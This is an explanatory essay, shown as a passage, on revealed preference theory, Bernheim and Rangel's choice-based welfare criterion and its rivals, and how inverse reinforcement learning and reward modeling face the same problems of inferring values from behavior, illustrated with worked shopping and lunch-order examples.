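# Revealed preference, behavioral welfare economics and the debate over inferring human values from behavior

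## What choices reveal: Samuelson's method and the evidence against it

Some AI researchers have proposed that a machine could learn human values by watching what people do. Their best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward function from an agent's observed behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much the agent values taking that action there.

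Economists have studied a closely related problem since 1938 under the name of revealed preference, a method that infers how a person ranks options from what they choose when other options were available. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as similar in spirit, and adds that work on revealed preference has made little use of IRL. The economists' debate, which is older, concerns how much an observer has to assume, beyond the choices themselves, to infer what a person wants or what is good for that person.

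### Samuelson's test

When Paul Samuelson was a young economist at Harvard, economists explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods. Nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to remove it from the theory of consumer demand. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that Austrian economists insisted that people act to maximize their utility. When asked what utility was, they answered that people would not have behaved as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Samuelson said that if the word "utility" is removed from this argument, all that remains is that people do what they do.

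Samuelson's 1938 article started from purchases instead. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, quote his plan of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He assumed only a demand function, which lists the goods a consumer buys at each set of prices and each income, and asked how much would follow from one simple restriction on it. The idea had come to him in an argument with Gottfried Haberler, one of his teachers. He saw that two observed shopping trips could refute the hypothesis that a consumer was maximizing utility.

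Economists now call the restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that a person who buys basket A when they can afford a different basket B never buys B when they can afford A.

Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs $1 and a cheese $2, and the shopper spends the full $10 on basket A, two loaves and four cheeses. The shopper could have afforded basket B, four loaves and two cheeses, which would have cost $8. In the second week the price of cheese rises to $3, and the shopper buys B, which now costs $10. Basket A would have cost $14. Both purchases are consistent with ranking A above B, and an economist who trusts that ranking can conclude that the price rise left the shopper worse off. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had made the consumer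 better off.

In a different version of the second week, a loaf costs $2 and a cheese $1. The shopper again spends $10 on B, but A would have cost only $8. Each week, the shopper has turned down the other basket even though it was cheaper. That breaks the weak axiom, and no stable ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases.

The test relies on assumptions as well as till receipts. The economist has to assume the shopper's tastes stayed the same from one week to the next, because someone who had stopped liking cheese would fail without making any mistake. Samuelson conceded in 1950 that he was also assuming people never reach satiation, the point at which they have had enough.

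He knew from early on that comparing purchases two at a time would not always be enough. For example, a shopper might have $14 to spend on apples, loaves and cheeses in each of three weeks. Basket 1 holds three apples, one loaf and three cheeses; basket 2 holds three apples, three loaves and one cheese; basket 3 holds one apple, three loaves and three cheeses. In the first week, an apple costs $1, a loaf $2 and a cheese $3. In the second week, they cost $3, $1 and $2, and in the third, $2, $3 and $1.

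| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $14 (bought) | $12 | $16 |
| Week 2 | $16 | $14 (bought) | $12 |
| Week 3 | $12 | $16 | $14 (bought) |

No two of these weeks violate the weak axiom. In the first week the shopper prefers basket 1 to basket 2, and when the shopper later buys basket 2, basket 1 is unaffordable. But together the three weeks' choices rank basket 1 above basket 2, basket 2 above basket 3, and basket 3 above basket 1, and no utility function can rank baskets in a circle. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, published in 1950, rules out such circles of any length. Houthakker proved that any demand function satisfying it could have come from a consumer with a utility function. Samuelson had conjectured a similar result but failed to prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and he credited Houthakker in the lecture.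 With only two goods, the weak axiom already rules out circles, so the strong axiom is unnecessary.

The result was awkward because a theory meant to do without utility turned out to be equivalent to utility theory. Bossert and Suzumura write that one could call this a "pathetic collapse" given the theory's declared purpose, though they think economists should have expected it.

Houthakker's theorem assumes that a consumer's purchases are known for every possible budget, but a real observer has only a finite list. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem covers that case, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses it as a method of IRL. Under Afriat's theorem, some utility function that rises with every good explains the list if and only if the list contains no circle like the one in the table. Such a circle is a chain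 in which each purchase cost at least as much as the next basket would have cost that day, and the last purchase cost strictly more than the first basket would have. A circle in which every comparison is a tie is allowed. If any such function fits, so does one that is continuous and concave (roughly, with diminishing returns), so no finite list of purchases can show that a person's utility lacks those properties.

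More than one utility function can fit choices that pass the test. If an extra dollar adds one unit of utility in either week for the earlier shopper, who bought A and then B after cheese had gone up to $3, Afriat's conditions require only that A be worth between 2 and 4 units more than B. The utility function built by Afriat's recipe ranks a third basket, seven loaves and two cheeses, above A if the gap is 2 and below A if it is 4, though both versions fit both purchases perfectly.

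More shopping trips could settle that disagreement, but they could not show how much better one basket is than another. Any function that keeps the baskets in the same order predicts the same purchases, whether it puts A one unit above B or a thousand. Economists call this a problem of identification, because even unlimited data on purchases of this sort would not single out one function and could at best reveal the ranking.

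### Two readings of a choice

Even when a person's choices pass all these tests, economists disagree about what the ranking has to do with welfare, which is how well the person's life or situation goes for them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) sets out two interpretations.

On the first reading, people have objectives, and their choices are evidence of them. An adviser who follows the ranking does so to serve those objectives. On the second reading, the economist need not look behind the choice. To call x revealed preferred to y is just to report that the person picks x when choosing between the two, and the economist defines welfare by that pick. Bernheim and Rangel build their own theory on the second reading.

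Samuelson can be cited both for the view that choice is evidence of a preference in the consumer's head and for the view that preference is a formal description of choice. His 1938 program of explaining behavior without utility fits the second view. In 1948, however, he wrote that the consumer "reveals his preference pattern" by his market behavior, "if there is such a consistent pattern", which sounds like the first. According to the commentary *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, classical utility theory starts with preference and derives choice from it, while revealed preference theory starts with choice and treats the preference ranking as a formal description of it.

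Even perfectly consistent choices can be poor evidence of well-being, which is a problem for the first reading. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives the case of a person who must either split a sum of money fairly with a partner or keep all of it. The person splits it to avoid feeling guilty, but might be happier still if somebody else imposed the unfair division, which would bring the money without the guilt. No choice could show this, because choosing to let someone else impose the unfair split would itself cause guilt. Bernheim also models a person whose guilt is so strong that they always pick the most virtuous option. Their choices satisfy the standard axioms and reveal exactly what they consider virtuous, but their well-being depends on something else that never affects a choice.

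The second reading avoids this difficulty because it makes no claim about well-being, but its defenders must explain why anyone should defer to choices. Bernheim suggests three grounds: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. The first brings back the question that the second reading was supposed to avoid. The other two are political or moral premises, which an observer could not derive from a record of a person's choices.

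### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen challenged both readings for two decades. In 1973 he pointed out that economists had been applying the weak axiom only to market purchases, usually without stating the restriction. He argued that if they treat it as an axiom for interpreting choices rather than as a hypothesis to test, they have no reason to limit it to market budgets, and it should hold for any menu of options. This made the method far more general, so that an analyst could apply it to jobs or lunches, but also opened it to cases in which sensible people seem to violate the axiom.

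Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* dealt with motives, and Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace its argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) reproduces Sen's example of a person who learns that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes the person sick, the concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes the person better off. If the person feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, the concern is commitment. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". If someone gives up a holiday to campaign against torture, an observer who infers welfare from choice will conclude that the campaign was better for that person, even if it was worse for them in every respect and they knew it.

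Sen complained that economists use a single preference ordering for too many purposes. In the passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, this ordering has to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their idea of what ought to be done and describe what they actually do. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions might be perfectly consistent but would also be "a bit of a fool". The objection is strongest against the first reading. A defender of the second can reply that a committed person's choices deserve respect too, but that stretches the word "welfare" beyond its ordinary meaning.

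Sen later objected to the idea of consistency itself. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one last apple, but would take that same apple if there were a second one. These choices violate the weak axiom, but they aren't odd to anyone who knows the rule about not taking the last apple.

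In another example, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person accepts. The person would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the longer menu carries information about the host.

The method can be defended against such cases. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) let the analyst list the options that a norm rules out on each menu, then apply suitably modified axioms to the rest. Once the last apple is excluded, the guest's choices are consistent again. For the tea example, they point to describing the outcomes more finely, so that having tea in a house where people take cocaine is a different outcome from having it in one that seems free of cocaine.

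Both repairs work, but they also support Sen's point, because the analyst has to know about the norm or the cocaine before making them. An analyst free to invent norms could rule out every option except the one the person picked, and any behavior would then count as consistent. The theory would reduce to "people do what they do," the empty formula Samuelson had complained of.

### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

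An observer could in principle learn the polite guest's reason by asking. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec studied an influence on choice that nobody would give as a reason. At the first meeting of a market research course in MIT's MBA program, they showed 55 students six products: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. The average retail price was about $70, which the students were not told. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay.

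Students could have to pay real money based on their answers. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count, and the selling procedure gave students an incentive to state their maximum truthfully.

The digits affected bids for all six products, even though they had nothing to do with what the products were worth. Students with numbers above the median bid between 57 and 107 percent more than those below it. The fifth of the class with the lowest numbers bid an average of $16.09 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the highest numbers bid $55.64. The corresponding figures were $8.64 and $27.91 for the average wine, and $9.55 and $20.64 for the chocolates. A fifth of this class is only eleven people, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the correlation between digits and bids was statistically significant for every product.

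One explanation is that the students did not know the goods well enough to price them. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at MIT and then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear such sounds again. Although everyone had just heard the sound, those who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40.

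This is a problem for revealed preference because the bids were orderly. More than 95 percent of the class valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. For example, a student whose number ends in 25 might be willing to pay something between $5 and $30 for the average wine. Because $25 falls inside that range, the student has no firm answer to the first question and perhaps says yes. The student then treats that answer as a precedent, reasons that the rare wine must be worth more than $25 too, and makes later bids consistent with it. A person who remembers past choices and tries to be consistent with them may never break an axiom of revealed preference, even though an arbitrary number set the starting point.

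A test of the weak axiom on one student's choices would therefore probably find no violations. Demand curves are no better as a check. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that consumers who picked affordable baskets at random would still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price rose.

This result is a problem for both readings. If choices are evidence of an underlying valuation, then on Ariely and colleagues' account the students had no exact valuation of the keyboard for their bids to reveal. If choices define welfare, then whether a keyboard is better for a student than $30 depends on a government identification number. No student answered under two different numbers, so this is an inference from comparing students, but it is a fair one because the digits are effectively random. However, the order within each pair of products stayed the same whatever the digits were, and only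 the rate at which students would trade the products for money changed.

### One lunch, two answers

Despite the digits' influence, each student still made a single orderly set of choices. Observers often see less order than that. Suppose a person's workplace serves a salad, a burger and a stale sandwich at lunch, though the menu varies. The person orders the day before on some days and at the counter on others, and has perfectly regular habits.

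| On the menu | Ordering the day before | Ordering at the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, burger | Salad | Burger |
| Salad, stale sandwich | Salad | Salad |
| Burger, stale sandwich | Burger | Burger |
| All three | Salad | Burger |

The orders in either column alone pass every test in this section. The day-before orders fit the ranking salad, burger, sandwich, and the counter orders fit burger, salad, sandwich. Together, they violate the weak axiom, because the person sometimes chooses the salad and sometimes the burger when both are available. Bernheim and Rangel call this a choice reversal, which means choosing x over y in one presentation or at one time, and y over x in another, with the same options available.

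Declaring salad and burger tied would not explain why the person's pick always depends on when they order, though it would explain why the pooled data include both choices.

Someone who reads choices as evidence of a preference can explain the table equally well in two ways. The person may really want the salad and give in at the counter, or may really want the burger and order salad the day before to seem sensible. Someone who defines welfare by choice has to conclude both that salad is better for the person than a burger and that a burger is better than salad. The stale sandwich comes last in both columns, which is the only ranking they share.

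## Welfare judgments when choices conflict: Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and its rivals

To judge whether the salad or the burger is better for the lunch customer, an economist could assume that some of the orders are mistakes, work out what kind of mistake the customer makes, and infer from that what the customer was trying to get. Kőszegi and Rabin proposed this approach in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007). Bernheim and Rangel took a different approach, which makes no claim about what the customer really wants.

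### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and a person turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails in favor of one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. Both bets offer an even chance of $120, but the rejected one pays $5 more otherwise. After three tails, the person makes the same mistake in the other direction, and with no earlier flips, they take the better bet. If the person values money equally however the coin lands, these choices reveal the gambler's fallacy, which here is the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

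Knowing about the fallacy helps the economist interpret other choices. After three heads, the same person prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Because the person expects tails, they are mainly comparing four oranges with five apples, so they must like oranges more, even though the bet they chose is a poor way to get them.

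*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), by the same two economists, turns this into a general method. The analyst first makes a mild assumption about preferences, for instance that people want more money, in order to infer their beliefs from their bets. The analyst then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities and, if they differ, looks for a theory of preferences and mistakes that explains these choices and as many others as possible.

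Choices cannot confirm the assumption in the first step. Someone could insist that the person has no false beliefs and simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a theory of this kind can fit any behavior. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it also predicts what the person will do in new situations, while the odd taste has to be assumed after seeing the choices.

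They also argue, as Bernheim does with the person who splits money out of guilt, that even choices free of mistakes cannot identify what is good for someone. Their extreme case is a person who would be happiest if a painful early death were the only option, but who prefers cake, and so picks it, whenever it is available. Asking this person to choose whether cake should be available does not help, because that choice already puts cake within reach.

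Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove this in general. For any record of choices and any menu in it, some assignment of happiness makes every recorded choice rational and that menu the best one for the person to face. This is because each choice compares options within one menu, so adding 1,000 units of happiness to everything on a single menu changes no choice.

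Common sense rules out the happy death, but other cases are harder. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They would choose the same way whether they didn't mind getting less than the stranger or minded a great deal but felt even worse about taking money from the stranger.

### The case against looking for hidden preferences

Bernheim objects that economists are too good at inventing explanations of this kind. One example is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience. At each moment, the person gives present pleasures full weight and multiplies all later ones by a factor β below 1, and also by an ordinary discount factor δ for each period of delay.

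Suppose a burger brings 6 more units of pleasure than a salad at lunch, but reduces health by 8 units the next day. Let β be ½ and δ be 1, so that there is no ordinary discounting. The day before, both effects lie in the future, and the burger scores ½ × (6 − 8) = −1 relative to the salad. At the counter, it scores 6 − ½ × 8 = 2. The person therefore orders the salad if ordering the day before, but the burger if ordering at the counter.

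On one interpretation, the person truly values all days equally but is irrationally drawn to whatever is immediate, so salad is better for them. On another, the person truly values each day half as much as the one before, but anxiety leads them to give too much weight to days further off, so the burger is better. Both interpretations predict the same choices in every situation, so we cannot tell which is right by collecting more data on choices. Bernheim lists six interpretations of the model, with different implications for welfare. He doubts that brain scans could show which is right, because the interpretations differ mostly in which part of the process they label "preference".

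Bernheim adds that unless an analyst rules out a decision process that picks the worst option, any theory can be reversed. The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved a similar result for machines that infer rewards from behavior. The coin example holds up better than the lunch example because a fair coin has a true probability to compare with the person's belief, while there is no such fact about how much a person ought to care about tomorrow.

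### Building the criterion

Bernheim and Rangel therefore start from the choices alone. They describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu of available options and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to evaluating the options. Examples of ancillary conditions are a default, an anchor such as the students' social security digits, or the time at which the person chooses. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation.

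The analyst must decide which features belong to the options and which are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, but the time at which the person chooses would not, so it is ancillary. Treating "salad I ordered yesterday" and "salad I ordered just now" as different dishes would remove the conflict at lunch, but it would also make the person's past orders useless to a manager deciding what to serve them. The manager would be offering "salad the manager ordered", which the person has never accepted or refused.

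By the same test, a person's hunger when ordering is an ancillary condition, but their hunger when eating is part of the option. The framework still works if analysts draw the line elsewhere.

Next, the analyst picks the welfare-relevant domain, G, which is the set of choices that will count as guidance about welfare. It may include every choice or leave some out. The criterion itself is the unambiguous choice relation, written P*. Option x ranks above option y when the person never chooses y, in any counted choice, while x is available:

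x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G such that X contains both x and y.

The person need not choose x each time, since they may prefer some third option to both.

P* never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. A person offered all three could not pick b, because a is available, or c, because b is available, or a, because c is available. This contradicts the framework's assumption that people always choose something. The same argument works for a circle of any length. Every finite menu therefore contains at least one option that P* ranks nothing above, and a series of "improvements" can never lead a planner back to the starting point.

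The proof needs the domain to include a choice from every finite menu. Without this, P* can rank options in a circle, as it does when applied only to the three weekly purchases of apples, loaves and cheeses, where the shopper could afford only two of the three baskets each week. Suppose the shopper now faces all three baskets and picks basket 1. Basket 3 no longer ranks above basket 1, because the shopper has chosen basket 1 with basket 3 available. This breaks the circle, but P* still isn't transitive, because it ranks basket 1 above basket 2 and basket 2 above basket 3 but does not rank basket 1 against basket 3.

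Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules a counted choice. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks some other option on the menu above the one the person picked. A criterion that ranked nothing would also never overrule a choice, but it would be useless. If P* does not rank x above y, the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available, so any criterion that does rank x above y overrules that choice.

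No policy can therefore improve on a choice that counts. Someone who claims that a nudge made people better off must first argue that those people's original choices should not count.

### Lunch and the anchored buyer

For the lunch orders, P* ranks the salad and the burger above the stale sandwich but does not rank the salad against the burger. By this criterion, a cafeteria that replaces the sandwich with either dish makes the person better off. If it replaces the burger with a salad, the criterion does not determine whether the person is better or worse off.

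Anchoring works similarly. A buyer might pay up to $10 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $30 after seeing a high one.

| Price | After a low anchor | After a high anchor | Ranking under P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Buys | Buys | Buying is better |
| $20 | Does not buy | Buys | None |
| $40 | Does not buy | Does not buy | Not buying is better |

Bernheim and Rangel model such a buyer with the utility function u(y) + d·v(z), where y is the money spent on other things, z is the amount of the good, and d depends on the anchor. Because d only multiplies v(z), a bundle that is better at both the lowest and highest values of d is also better at every value in between, so the analyst only has to check those two. The range of prices at which P* gives no ranking shrinks as the anchor's effect shrinks, and P* approaches ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general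 version of this result, which supports the common view that standard welfare economics is roughly right when people's inconsistencies are small.

### Which choices should count

An analyst who wants more rankings can remove choices from the domain, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. P* then keeps all its existing rankings and may gain new ones, as long as the remaining domain still covers every finite menu.

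Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude choices on evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone picks x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. American visitors to Britain make this kind of mistake when they look left before stepping into the road and miss the traffic coming from the right. In this framework, a choice is a mistake if the person made it in such suspect conditions and their choices in other conditions contradict it. Bernheim and Rangel also apply the idea to addiction, citing evidence that drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would exclude choices made around those cues.

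Bernheim and Rangel consider other grounds for discarding choices, with reservations. An analyst could keep choices that form a coherent pattern and drop isolated anomalies, but any single choice is coherent by itself, so somebody must decide how wide the pattern has to be. Counting only simple choices between two options may bring back cycles, in which a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A. An analyst could also follow what the person usually does, but the result depends on how one counts the occasions, and the person may understand the options best in a rare setting.

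None of this settles the lunch case. Salad ranks above burger if the analyst excludes the orders made at the counter, and below it if the analyst excludes the advance orders. One can argue that the earlier choice is wiser because temptation has not yet set in, or that people overthink a reward from a distance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them.

Asking the person which of their choices should count does not help either. They would have to answer at least a day ahead, which would make the answer another choice from a distance, so it cannot show whether such choices deserve priority. Asking them to choose between the two kinds of choice at a higher level would raise the same problem again, with no natural place to stop. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone cannot resolve the dispute. They prefer to count both choices and accept the ambiguity.

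### Too few rankings?

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that P* typically ranks few pairs of options, and fewer still as data accumulate. If the person picks y over x in a single new setting, P* no longer ranks x above y, even if that ranking held in every earlier setting. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, likewise favor welfare analysis that starts from a model of how the person decides, though they acknowledge that this approach has problems too.

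Such a model can rank options that P* cannot. For example, Rubinstein and Salant study satisficing, in which a person goes through the options in order and takes the first that is good enough, or goes back and takes the best if none is. Suppose the lunch menu always lists the burger first, then the salad, then the sandwich, and that the person's standards vary with when they order. On the day before, they pass over the burger and take the salad, so the burger was not good enough and the salad must be better. At the counter, their standards are lower and they take the burger without considering the salad, so under this model they still prefer the salad.

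But the answer depends heavily on the model. If the menu lists the salad first, the same table of orders implies that the person prefers the burger.

A model can even reverse a ranking that P* does make. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, with desserts in place of their letters, a person once ranks cake first, then berries, apple and doughnut. Another time the order is doughnut, berries, apple, cake. Berries come above apple both times, so P* ranks berries higher. But suppose that whenever the person mistakenly reverses two desserts, they also reverse everything between them in their true ranking. If the first ranking were the true one, the second would have apple above cake by mistake. Berries lie between those two, so the second ranking should also have apple above berries, but it doesn't. Only two possible true rankings pass this test, and both place apple above berries.

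The example shows that unanimous choices can mislead if the same process distorts all of them, but it assumes that the choices are mistaken and doesn't establish it. An analyst can reject a model that fails to fit the data, but several models may fit. Bernheim made this point in 2008 about an earlier proposal by Manzini and Mariotti, in which people first discard whole categories of options and then choose by preference. A rival model, in which people first keep the options that they can justify, allows exactly the same choices. Fitting the data is therefore no reason to trust one model's account of welfare over the other's.

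### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the search for true preferences more broadly. They argue that many behavioral economists treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent would have chosen without the shell's interference. They object that nobody explains this agent's psychology or why it should have coherent preferences.

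In one of their cases, students who had just received a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to give it up, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The experiment doesn't show which figure is wrong, even if the difference looks irrational. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Here too, the results don't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because prices rank the options objectively.

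That exception also covers the coin example, which relies on a false belief about a fair coin. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who claims to know that the lunch customer really wants the salad.

The objection about an inner rational agent largely does not apply to P* itself. Bernheim and Rangel do not assume that the person has a true preference between salad and burger, and Bernheim points out that the criterion works even for people who have no underlying preferences, such as someone who chooses by running through a checklist. The objection applies more to pruning. Deleting a choice because the room was dark requires no inner agent, but Bernheim and Rangel go further for people with dementia or severe brain injuries, most of whose choices may be suspect. They suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decision-making is intact. For someone paralyzed by anxiety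 attacks, they would predict what the person would choose with the same feelings but working decision circuits, and that imagined chooser looks a lot like the inner rational agent.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim responded to challenges from behavioral economics with revised premises and a framework meant to subsume the rival approaches. The analyst first identifies which choices merit deference, then builds a welfare criterion from them. Models of mistakes can be used for the first step, but Bernheim warns that they often require stronger assumptions about how people decide than the evidence supports.

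The welfare judgment therefore depends mostly on the first step. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, examines two ways to take that step. Counting only choices that stay the same across contexts and times leaves a case like the snacks undecided. Counting only choices that people make after rational deliberation could decide it, but the observer would then need to know how people made each choice as well as what they chose.

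Many applied economists have returned to modeling welfare and mistakes together. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes a growing body of work that assumes people pursue their own welfare imperfectly, and argues that there is now evidence for its value. Philosophers still debate the idea of welfare behind such work. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends the view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they would have if well informed. It responds to recent objections from economists and philosophers of science.

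## Inverse reinforcement learning as revealed preference over time

Many choices matter mainly for what they lead to. A driver takes a slow turn to reach a fast road, and a bus company pays for a new engine to avoid a breakdown. To infer values from such choices, an observer has to work out how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from what follows. AI researchers do this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

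### From behavior to a reward function

IRL models behavior as a series of situations, called states. In each state the person picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. For a driver, the state might be the current stretch of road, and the actions might be the available turns. IRL also applies an ordinary discount factor to later rewards, here called β rather than δ.

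In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and a computer searches for the policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer supplies the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a record of what a person did, and the computer searches for a reward function that would make this behavior sensible. The observer usually also assumes that the person knows the transition probabilities.

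The engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of this problem for control systems in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behavior was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. A reward function that depends only on the state makes the behavior optimal exactly when, in every state, the observed action leads on average to next states with at least as much long-run value as any other action would.

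A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a tie-breaking rule that selects the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. The observed behavior provides no evidence for this rule. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the methods of economists and AI researchers, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite a later proof that the rule amounts to expecting in advance that few things carry any reward.

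### One formula from two fields

Real people rarely do the same thing every time. If a driver takes the highway on nine days out of ten, a model of strict optimality can only treat the two routes as tied. Later versions of IRL use the softmax, or logit, choice rule, under which people choose better actions more often but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions available in that state. Q(s,a) is the action's long-run value, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The scale σ measures how noisy the choices are. As σ approaches zero, the probability that the person takes the best action approaches one.

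Economists arrived at this rule by assuming that people have reasons an observer cannot see. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden developed models of single choices in which each option's value has a part the observer can see and a part only the chooser knows, which the model treats as random. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the survey, extended these models to sequences of choices and applied them to the replacement of bus engines. A manager may replace one bus's engine but not another's at the same mileage because of a noise that the records leave out. If the hidden parts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the manager's choices follow the softmax rule exactly, even though they are not random to the manager.

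Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same rule from information theory in 2010. Their method, maximum-causal-entropy IRL, first adds up features of the observed behavior, such as miles driven or turns taken. It then picks the most random policy that matches those totals on average, to avoid assuming more than the data require. The solution is a softmax policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features.

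Rawat and Rust call Ziebart's method "nearly isomorphic" to Rust's models. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, note that the two methods originated independently and show that they are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with matching scales, the same reward function produces the same policy in both models. Behavior alone therefore cannot show whether a person has hidden tastes or randomizes.

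### The lunch customer again

The softmax rule gives a definite answer where Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives none. Suppose an observer sees 100 of the lunch customer's orders from a menu of salad and burger, ignores when the customer ordered, and sets the scale to 1. Lunch is a single choice here, so each option's long-run value equals its reward, and the reward for salad minus the reward for burger equals the logarithm of the ratio of salad orders to burger orders.

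If 90 of the orders come from the counter and 10 from the day before, the record contains 90 burgers and 10 salads, and the burger's inferred reward exceeds the salad's by ln 9, or about 2.2. With 10 counter orders and 90 advance orders, the salad's inferred reward is higher by the same amount. The customer has the same habits in both cases, so the answer depends entirely on the mix of occasions the observer saw. P* avoids this problem because it does not depend on how often the person makes each choice.

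The size of the gap means little by itself. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) points out that behavior does not separately identify the scale of the rewards and the amount of noise. A gap of 4.4 with a noise scale of 2 fits the lunch orders equally well.

The observer could instead make the time of ordering part of the state. The model would then fit every order, but it would only restate the choice reversal as a difference in rewards.

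Developers who train language models on human comparisons commonly use the same logit form, in which the difference between two answers' rewards determines how likely a person is to prefer one of them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* that most work on learning rewards from demonstrations or comparisons assumes a model of how people decide, which may make the results less robust.

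### Hidden tastes or mistakes

In the record with 90 burgers, the model treats the 10 salad choices as random. If the cafeteria dropped the salad, the effect on the customer's welfare would depend on where that randomness comes from.

On the economists' interpretation, the customer chose the better option every time. On ten days something unseen, perhaps a heavy breakfast, made the salad worth more than the burger. Suppose the salad's reward is 0 and the burger's is ln 9. The formula for the average value of the best available option then gives ln 10, or 2.30, for the full menu and 2.20 for the burger alone, so dropping the salad makes the customer slightly worse off.

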